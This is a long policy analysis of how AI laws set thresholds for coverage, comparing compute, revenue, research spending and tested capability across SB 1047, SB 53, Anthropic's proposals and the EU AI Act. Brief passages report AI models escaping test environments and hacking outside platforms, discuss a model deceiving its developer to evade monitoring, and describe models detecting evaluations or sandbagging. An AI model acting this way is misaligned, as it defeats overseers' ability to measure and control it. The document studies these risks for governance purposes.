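Copying a threshold lets a developer that operates in several states do one calculation for all of them. But the same threshold has a different effect as models grow. In 2023 the 10^26 threshold was nearly five times the compute of the largest known model. By late 2026 the figure commonly given for leading models was 10^27, ten times the threshold. Biden chose 10^26 as a provisional trigger for reports on models that did not yet exist. When it takes effect in New York in January 2027, companies will already have models that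 exceed it.

### SB 1047 and its cost test

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any smaller model that its developer expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained above that level. The second part would have lowered the threshold automatically as training methods improved, but it would also have required developers to compare a model they had not yet trained with models from 2024.

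Wiener later dropped that clause and added a second condition, that training must have cost more than $100 million. By Clark's estimate, 10^26 operations cost $104 million at the time, so the two tests covered almost the same models when the bill reached the governor. They would soon have diverged as computing prices fell. If prices halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $52 million and no longer be covered, and the bill would apply only above about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. The final bill would therefore have exempted larger models over time, whereas the first version would have covered smaller ones.

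A cost test has some merit if the aim is to spare companies that cannot afford compliance, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a model doesn't become safer when chips get cheaper. Cost also depends on which chips a developer uses. Without the allowance for failed runs, Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $69 million on H100 chips and $119 million on the older A100. Two developers could therefore have used the same amount of compute, and only the one with older chips would have been covered.

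These details mattered because the duties were heavy. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused harm, the developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a model that just met the cost test, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

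Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for how people would use a model and applied strict rules to even the basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any regulation should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

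The objection about smaller models applies to any threshold based on size. A lower threshold would have partly answered it but would also have covered more companies, and Newsom was worried about holding back innovation too.

### From $100 million to $500 million

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the compute figure of 10^26 and mainly required developers to disclose information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved an earlier version by ten votes to none. Wiener then narrowed the bill before a further hearing on September 11, 2025, "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee. He raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, removed the requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

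The committee's analysis lists the groups that still opposed the bill or wanted further changes, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. The $500 million figure was a compromise, and the analysis gives no evidence that companies with revenues between $100 million and $500 million posed less risk or could not afford to comply.

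The change removed most of the duties for companies between the two figures. A developer above 10^26 operations with $300 million in revenue, for example, no longer had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It still had to report serious incidents and publish a short description of each new model. That description covers little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company, which most companies already publish.

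California counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates from every line of business. A supermarket chain that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer even if it earned nothing from AI. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales would not qualify, although it could afford to comply and might have a more dangerous model. Revenue is therefore a reasonably good measure of ability to pay only for companies that already have sales.

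Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had suggested a way to cover such laboratories, with possible cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. California adopted only a revenue test, but Anthropic still supported SB 53. It called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

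Illinois later went further than California on independent audits, one of the points Wiener had conceded. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have these audits annually from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### The dispute over a federal threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a lower compute figure in its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic 2026), which it wrote mainly for the US government. The rules would apply to a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic based the conditions on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", but the framework includes no data to support the compute figure. Anthropic adds that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a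 threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

That October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to its 10^25 threshold. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the rules would favour established companies such as Anthropic, because large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

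Sacks is right that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is no longer near the frontier. Whether his point about start-ups holds depends on the other conditions. Cimino said the draft bill translates the framework into legislative language, and the framework exempts companies with both low revenue and low research spending. The table applies three sets of rules to four hypothetical developers that earn all their revenue from AI and have no affiliates.

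| Largest model (operations) | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | $50 million | $200 million | Presumed high-impact | Not covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^25 | None | $1.5 billion | Presumed high-impact | Not covered | Covered |
| 3 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $800 million | Presumed high-impact | Not covered | Covered |
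| 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $300 million | Presumed high-impact | Lighter duties | Not covered |

The first developer is the kind of start-up that Sacks wants to protect, and the framework would not regulate it. The objection is much stronger against the EU AI Act, which has no size condition. In the last row, Anthropic's framework is more lenient than California's law, even though its compute figure is lower, because it exempts small developers while California's law gives them a lighter set of duties.

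Sacks's word "eventually" raises a harder problem, because as computing gets cheaper, more and more companies will train models above 10^25, and the compute threshold will exclude hardly anyone. Coverage would then depend on revenue and research spending. A successful software company with an unremarkable model could pass $500 million in AI revenue and face rules written for the most dangerous systems.

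The best argument for 10^25 is that training methods are improving. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months up to 2023. If that rate continued, the compute needed would fall to an eighth in two years, so a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 in 2024. If legislators were right to worry about the 2024 model, they should also worry about the 2026 one, unless society has become better protected since. By the same reasoning, the threshold would need to be even lower by 2028.

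Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations because the lower threshold would catch too many models, including earlier generations that probably posed no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since an agency can properly examine only a limited number. One suggestion was to set the threshold at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run, which would give 10^26 if leading models now take about 10^27 operations. The Commission kept the threshold at 10^25 in its July 2025 guidelines.

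The two sides want the threshold to serve different purposes, and no single figure can serve both for long. Sacks's argument assumes that it should pick out the leading companies, so it has to rise as those companies use more compute. Anthropic's stated reason concerns catching every model with a given capability, which requires a threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient.

The main competing bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23 with Republican and Democratic cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act's requirements include independent audits and vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced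 AI* (2026). Obernolte wants oversight to focus on "the largest developers and most advanced models". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, spoke of regulating only a handful of companies. Their stated aim is close to what Sacks says he would accept.

Many safety advocates also prefer the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft, for reasons unrelated to the compute threshold. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves and would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. A lower threshold would do little for safety if the government could rarely act against the models above it.

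Both bills would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a federal threshold would replace the states' figures. Congress was not close to choosing one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one with audit and incident-reporting requirements for advanced developers, but that none had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

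## Choosing what an AI threshold should measure

The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic was mostly about the value of a compute threshold. Before choosing a value, a drafter has to decide whether to measure compute at all. Events in 2026 made that decision harder, because Anthropic trained some very capable models with less compute than the thresholds in state laws, and serious incidents fell outside California's reporting rules.

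### Five tests for a quantity

An AI threshold should measure a quantity that tracks the danger the law is meant to reduce. Developers should know the figure before they train a model, or at least before they release it, because they can't comply with a duty to secure a model during training if they learn only afterwards that it applied. The figure should be inexpensive to calculate, and outsiders should be able to check it. Developers shouldn't be able to change the figure without changing the danger.

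The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) includes three of these tests but leaves out resistance to manipulation. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether anyone else can verify it. The department must also keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier of AI development, which are not exactly the same as dangerous models.

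Verification matters because companies may not volunteer that a law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and many did nothing.

The table grades five quantities for a law against catastrophic harm. The grades are rough judgements, and a law with another purpose would need a different second column.

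| Quantity | Tracks the danger | Known in time | Outsiders can check | Cheap to determine | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fair, but weakening | Good (before training) | Fair | Good | Good, for a given training method |
| Company revenue | Poor | Good (last year's accounts) | Good | Good | Fair |
| AI research spending | Fair | Good (last year's accounts) | Fair | Fair | Fair |
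| Number of users | Fair | Poor (after release) | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Tested capability | Good | Fair (after training) | Fair | Poor | Poor |

A threshold based on the number of users suits a law about how heavily society depends on a product. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lets regulators consider whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. User numbers are less suited to a law about misuse, because a single user could misuse a model to make a weapon. If anyone can download the model, the developer may not know how many people use it, although the websites that host it could count downloads.

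Research spending is a better indicator of danger than revenue, because companies usually have to spend heavily to reach the frontier. But accountants would have to separate AI research from a company's other work, and a company might reclassify some research salaries as other expenses to stay under the threshold.

Tested capability comes closest to measuring the danger, but tests are expensive and an outside tester needs access to the model. No quantity does well on every criterion, so a drafter who relies on one has to accept its weakness or add another to compensate for it.

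### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) made an early case for measuring compute. They started from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and people rely on them more, so their failures matter more.

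A company can also estimate compute before training. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so the company has to estimate the number of operations for its budget anyway. It can then strengthen its security before the run starts.

A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. This check is weaker for developers that own their data centres, where it may matter most, because they have no outside provider to confirm their usage.

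Heim and Koessler's best argument for measuring compute is that a developer who uses less of it to stay under a threshold, while keeping the same design and training method, gets a weaker model, so avoiding the law also reduces the danger. However, a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

They called compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and wanted regulators to use it only as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency screens polluted sites in a similar way, with a full ecological assessment only where a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. In 2025, Erben and colleagues also kept compute as the measure but wanted a higher threshold.

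SB 53 has a similar two-stage structure. A large frontier developer must explain how it will decide whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it will do about them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the law lets the company choose its own standards and methods but then requires it to follow them.

The second stage can clear a harmless model above the compute line, but it can't catch a dangerous model below the line, because the law doesn't require anyone to test it. The initial filter should therefore miss very few dangerous models, even if it catches many harmless ones.

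### How the link to danger weakens

Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler acknowledged that none of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8, and each quantity affected only the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51 squared).

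The link between a model's capability and the harm it does is especially loose. That harm also depends on things a count of operations doesn't measure: who wants to misuse the model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society can cope.

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. She pointed to small new models that outperformed much larger old ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, had 8 billion parameters but outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion and came out about seven months earlier.

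That comparison overstates the problem for compute thresholds, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 3.5 trillion for Falcon 180B. At six operations per parameter per token, training took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold drop in about seven months is still a serious problem for a fixed compute threshold, but the example is stronger evidence against a threshold based on parameters.

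Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the purpose of compute thresholds. A threshold that serves only as a filter can be crude. This is a fair answer to a complaint about false positives, but it doesn't help if the most capable models start to fall below the threshold, which three developments make more likely.

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a finished product. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that it can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Yet fine-tuning, one of the main post-training methods, usually added only about 1 percent to the operation count at the time. Heim and Koessler therefore suggested leaving post-training out of the count and capturing its effects by testing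 the finished model, though this works only for models that reach the testing stage.

Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model gains many of the stronger one's abilities with a fraction of the compute. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but legislators removed that coverage in March 2026 when they adopted California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

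Developers have also shifted computation from training to use. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps account for much of its computation. A user who pays for more steps can get better answers from the same model, but the amount of computation used in training does not change. The Center for Data Innovation concludes that models with identical capabilities may face different rules.

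*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) adds that new model designs need less compute to train, which could make the thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals. For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues would not use compute alone. They also note that models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold chosen for language models may be far too high for models that design proteins.

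### An input compared with a result

Analysts calculate the efficiency gap from the votes and seats that the parties are fighting over, so they don't need a scientific theory to connect the number to the election result. People can disagree about whether a 13 percent gap is unfair or likely to last, but the party on the losing side did get fewer seats for its votes. A compute threshold measures an input instead, which is like judging a district map by how many hours its drafters spent at the computer. A court would rather examine the map itself, even though more hours might well produce a more effective gerrymander.

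Legislators accept an input such as training compute as the measure for AI because waiting to measure the harm itself could be too dangerous. A court can replace a district map before the next election, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Freedom to Vote Act dealt with a milder version of this timing problem by applying past votes to new districts. Regulators can't use past catastrophes in the same way to estimate the harm a new AI model would cause.

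The two measures also need different kinds of evidence. More election data would not have answered Chief Justice Roberts's objection that the Constitution contains no definition of a fair map. Researchers can test whether compute predicts capability by examining many models above and below a threshold. A compute threshold can therefore lose its justification as new models appear, even if nobody changes their mind about which harms matter.

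### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier.

Under SB 53, such a model is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Its developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it, include it in a plan for catastrophic risks, or report critical safety incidents involving it to the state. This is true even if the developer counts as a frontier developer because it has trained another model above the threshold, since these duties apply only to its frontier models.

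A developer may publish the same information voluntarily, so the public doesn't necessarily know less about these models. But the state can't fine a developer for not publishing it, because the law doesn't require publication. The EU's lower threshold would still cover a model trained with, for example, 5 × 10^25 operations.

McCandlish's statement is hard to reconcile with the common estimate that leading models take about 10^27 operations, and either explanation is a problem for the 10^26 threshold. If both are right, some frontier models used less than a tenth of the compute of others, which makes compute a poor guide to capability. If the estimate is too high, outsiders misjudged the compute of the models they most wanted to regulate, which means compute is hard for them to check.

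Anthropic has proposed a federal threshold of 10^25, so the disclosure supports the company's own position. It also comes from only one company and covers only one year. But McCandlish was in a position to know, and a handful of frontier models below the line is enough to show that the threshold misses models it was meant to cover. Lowering it might cover those models, but it would not solve the problems of distillation and run-time reasoning.

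### The incidents that SB 53 missed

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. California officials said one such incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

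SB 53 requires a report only if the incident involves a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and fits the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition can therefore exclude an incident even when the model is above the compute threshold. The table applies the four parts of that definition to a hypothetical case in which a model breaks into another company's computers, injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage.

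| Type of critical safety incident | Further condition | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results | No |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | The risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Probably not |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury results | No |
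| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increases catastrophic risk | Possibly |

Most break-ins of this kind fall outside the definition of an incident, so they would not have to be reported even if the compute line were lowered to 10^23. The fourth type of incident could apply if the model had deceived its developer, but a model can exploit a weakness in another company's software without deceiving anyone.

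The compute threshold could also have prevented reporting, depending on how much training the models had received. A legislature that wants reports of such incidents should therefore change both conditions. If it broadened only the definition of an incident, a break-in by one of the Claude models McCandlish described would still not have to be reported.

California's legislators had considered wider coverage. An earlier version of SB 53 reached foundation models below the compute line, and later amendments excluded them, according to the California State Assembly. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad range of data.)

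The final law also has a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which applies to its whistleblower protections. This definition covers any foundation model, with no compute minimum, and includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that damages only property. The law could therefore protect a frontier developer's employee who is responsible for such risks and discloses a serious danger from a model below 10^26 operations, even though the company would have no duty to report an incident involving that model.

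In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations that would address both obstacles, including wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the state should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and it treats which companies to cover as one of the main questions in carrying out the law.

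Standards for every AI company would remove the need for a size threshold, at least for basic duties, but they would conflict with one of SB 53's stated aims, to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Whether that matters depends on how demanding the standards are. A small company would spend little on a duty to report break-ins until one happened, but independent testing throughout development, which the agency also recommends, could be expensive.

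### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan instead proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. A company could be covered, for example, if its annual spending on AI research and development passed a threshold, and its duties would then cover its work as a whole.

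They argue that compute has become a less reliable trigger and that many risks come from how a company behaves. Thieves can steal a model if its developer has poor security, and a company can use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. A rule that applies to one finished model at a time is badly suited to those problems. A company-based rule also avoids arguments about whether each new version has crossed the threshold.

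Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of thresholds based on general features of a company. By head count, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small beside established companies, while a huge firm in another industry could be covered because it is experimenting with AI. This is a good objection to counting employees or total revenue, but a much weaker one to measuring AI research spending. A threshold based on that spending would cover the huge firm only if it invested heavily in AI.

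Bommasani and colleagues' other objection, which is harder to answer, is that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. A spending threshold could miss such a company, and outsiders might be unable to check the accounts of a private firm abroad.

A compute threshold would not necessarily do better. DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Company-based rules are no worse in this case, but their supporters still need another way to cover the model.

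Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies will avoid the rules by staying just below 10^26 operations or by structuring their business to stay under the $500 million revenue line. California counts the revenue of affiliates together, so a company can't get under the line simply by splitting itself into affiliates, and a spending rule could count affiliates' spending the same way. But moving spending from one account to another doesn't make a developer's models any safer, whereas cutting compute usually means giving up some capability.

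A further objection is that a company-wide rule could burden a large developer's harmless products. The table compares three triggers for three hypothetical models.

| Model | More than 10^26 operations | Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Dangerous capability in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's new frontier model, 8 × 10^25 operations | Missed | Covered | Covered |
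| Large company's translation model, 10^22 operations | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small company's distilled model, 10^24 operations, with dangerous abilities | Missed | Missed | Covered, if someone tests it |

The spending rule covers the frontier model that the compute rule misses. It also covers the translation model, which is a false positive. A legislature can keep the burden of that error low by requiring the company to secure its systems, report incidents and briefly screen its models, with full testing only for models that might be dangerous. Spending then serves as the initial filter, as compute does in Heim and Koessler's design.

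A legislature could also cover any developer that crosses either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. That would include a small company that trains an unusually large model, which a spending threshold alone might miss. Anthropic's 2026 framework instead covers only developers that cross the compute threshold, so it excludes a developer whose models are all below 10^25, however much that developer spends.

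Neither threshold covers the small company's distilled model. The EU AI Act partly addresses this gap by letting a panel of scientists alert regulators to a model that may pose a systemic risk, even if it falls below the numerical thresholds. Regulators can also consider test results, the size of the training data and the number of business users. But the panel must first learn that a model is dangerous, and a small developer may have little reason to run the tests that would reveal the danger.

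## Defining and testing a capability threshold

A capability threshold applies a law to models based on what they can do, so it can cover a dangerous model that compute and spending thresholds both miss. To write one, a drafter has to describe the harm, name the ability that would let someone cause it, choose tests for that ability, decide what result meets the threshold, and say who determines whether a model has met it.

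AI companies have more experience than legislators in defining and testing capability thresholds. Anthropic published its first capability thresholds in 2023 as part of a voluntary safety policy, and other developers followed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, such policies became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

### From a biological attack to a test result

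Anthropic went through all five steps in 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4. The most important harm was an attack with a biological weapon. Few people have the skills for such an attack, and Anthropic was concerned that a model might give those skills to many more. Its policy therefore defined the capability as significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a biological weapon and use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still uses nearly the same words.

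The tests had to be indirect, since nobody can let volunteers build a weapon to see whether a model helps. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. The unaided plans scored an average of 25 percent and the assisted plans 63 percent, so the model multiplied the average score by about 2.5. Researchers call this kind of improvement uplift. Someone with a good plan would still be far from having a working weapon. The ratio also depends heavily on the unaided group's score. If that group had averaged 20 percent, the same 63 percent would have meant an uplift of more than three times.

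The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force didn't define how much uplift was too much. A model could keep the company's standard safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether they were.

Anthropic did not find that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out. It therefore released the model in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous questions about weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. A regulator who had to prove that the model had crossed the threshold would probably have lost on the same evidence. Putting the burden on the developer made sense here because a false positive would have blocked some biologists' harmless questions, while a false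 negative could have helped someone carry out an attack.

### Adjectives in place of numbers

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, like Anthropic's policy, define capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls. The table paraphrases one threshold for each kind of harm, using the versions that OpenAI published in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025.

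| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use one | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Gives groups with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Removes bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
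| AI research | Can replace all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | Is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Has substantially accelerated progress, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 |

Most of these thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe". In Kaplow's terms, this makes them closer to standards than to rules, because people decide most of what the words mean when they assess a particular model. The company that wants to release the model makes that decision, not a court. Two careful companies could test the same model, apply the words honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

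The three policies also use different baselines. OpenAI measured help for novices against the tools available in 2021, so its baseline doesn't rise as AI improves. If a company instead compared each new model with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model giving significantly more help than the last.

Numbers appear mainly in the thresholds for AI research, where a company can measure its own progress. Anthropic also uses a few to describe who or what a model would replace. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns models that could replace one of the world's leading specialists, and it supposes there are perhaps hundreds of them. A model counts as a replacement for Anthropic's own researchers only if it costs no more than five times as much as they do. These figures make the descriptions more precise, but testers can't tell from them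 what score to look for.

Anthropic's earliest policy was closer to a set of rules. It specified how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities, and it required a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced both with general requirements, and it replaced tests chosen in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the science of testing was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. Those are good reasons, but the change also gave Anthropic more discretion in assessing its own models.

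### Tests that give the wrong answer

Testers can easily make a model look weaker than it is by writing poor instructions, giving it too little time or withholding software that a real attacker would have. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in one attempt out of ten. A tester who tries once will probably report failure, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). The definition of a threshold should therefore include the number of attempts allowed. The right number depends on the harm, since a hacker can often retry unnoticed, whereas a failed laboratory procedure uses up time and materials.

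Testers also have to choose which version of the model to examine. A model that refuses to discuss weapons may still contain the knowledge, and anyone who downloads its weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200 of computing. If a developer plans to publish the weights, a test of the model with its refusals intact measures little. Toh and Jain add that a result for the original model doesn't apply to other people's modified copies.

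A model may also recognise that it is being tested and appear safer than it is, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case that models might detect evaluations more often than the company believes and might have stronger hidden capabilities. Repeating the same test does not help with either problem, just as a court cannot remove a flaw shared by several IQ tests by averaging the scores.

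A benchmark also stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, because it can no longer separate them. *wunan's shortform*, on LessWrong, discusses an Anthropic system card, a report that accompanies a model, in which the company said all its tests of AI research ability were close to that point. Harder tests help only for a time. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) cited an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI's ability at software development was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a test with room for a fourfold improvement would last 14 months. By November, METR's own researchers were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

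A common error that overstates a model's capability is letting a benchmark's questions and answers into the training data, since the model can then score well by remembering them. But most of the errors above make a dangerous model look safe, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one unless the testers can show that they tried hard.

### Fourteen successes in 20 trials

Even a perfect test leaves sampling error. Suppose a statute sets the line at a 60 percent success rate on a group of hacking tasks, and a model succeeds in 14 of 20 trials. Its observed rate, 70 percent, is above the line. For an observed rate p in n trials, a standard formula gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

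(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 48 to 85 percent, so the model's true rate could plausibly be above or below 60 percent.

The result depends on which side has the burden of proof and what it must prove. The table shows every possible score in 20 trials, with both sides held to the 95 percent interval.

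| Successes in 20 trials | 95 percent interval | If the regulator must prove the model is above 60 percent | If the developer must prove it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | Entirely below 60 percent | Not covered | Not covered |
| 8 to 16 | Includes 60 percent | Not covered | Covered |
| 17 to 20 | Entirely above 60 percent | Covered | Covered |

Nine of the 21 possible scores are in the middle row, where the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. A rule that sets a threshold of 60 percent without assigning that burden omits what matters most for models near the threshold. Comparing the observed rate directly with 60 percent removes the need to assign a burden, but then one lucky or unlucky trial can change the outcome.

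More trials narrow the interval. With 70 successes in 100 trials, it is about 60.4 to 78 percent, so its lower end is just above the threshold. With 140 in 200, it is 63 to 76 percent. These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Testers who run the same five tasks 40 times each learn much less about hacking in general than about those five tasks.

Trials with human participants are slower and more expensive to repeat. Suppose 10 percent of volunteers can complete a laboratory procedure unaided, and a statute sets its threshold at a model that doubles that rate to 20 percent. Testers would need about 200 volunteers with the model and 200 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real doubling at the usual 5 percent significance level. A developer that releases several models a year could hardly run a trial of that size for each one.

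### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

In November 2026, a similar uncertainty affected a numerical threshold. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

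Doubling here means achieving two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much compute and make algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, a year would bring two successive ninefold improvements, or 81-fold in total.

Doubling overall progress is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that AI would have to make researchers' work four to nine times as fast to double overall progress at first, and perhaps ten times as fast to sustain that pace. Progress also depends on other inputs, and researchers still have to wait for compute to run their experiments. If Anthropic had written "doubles researchers' productivity", it would probably have met the threshold much earlier.

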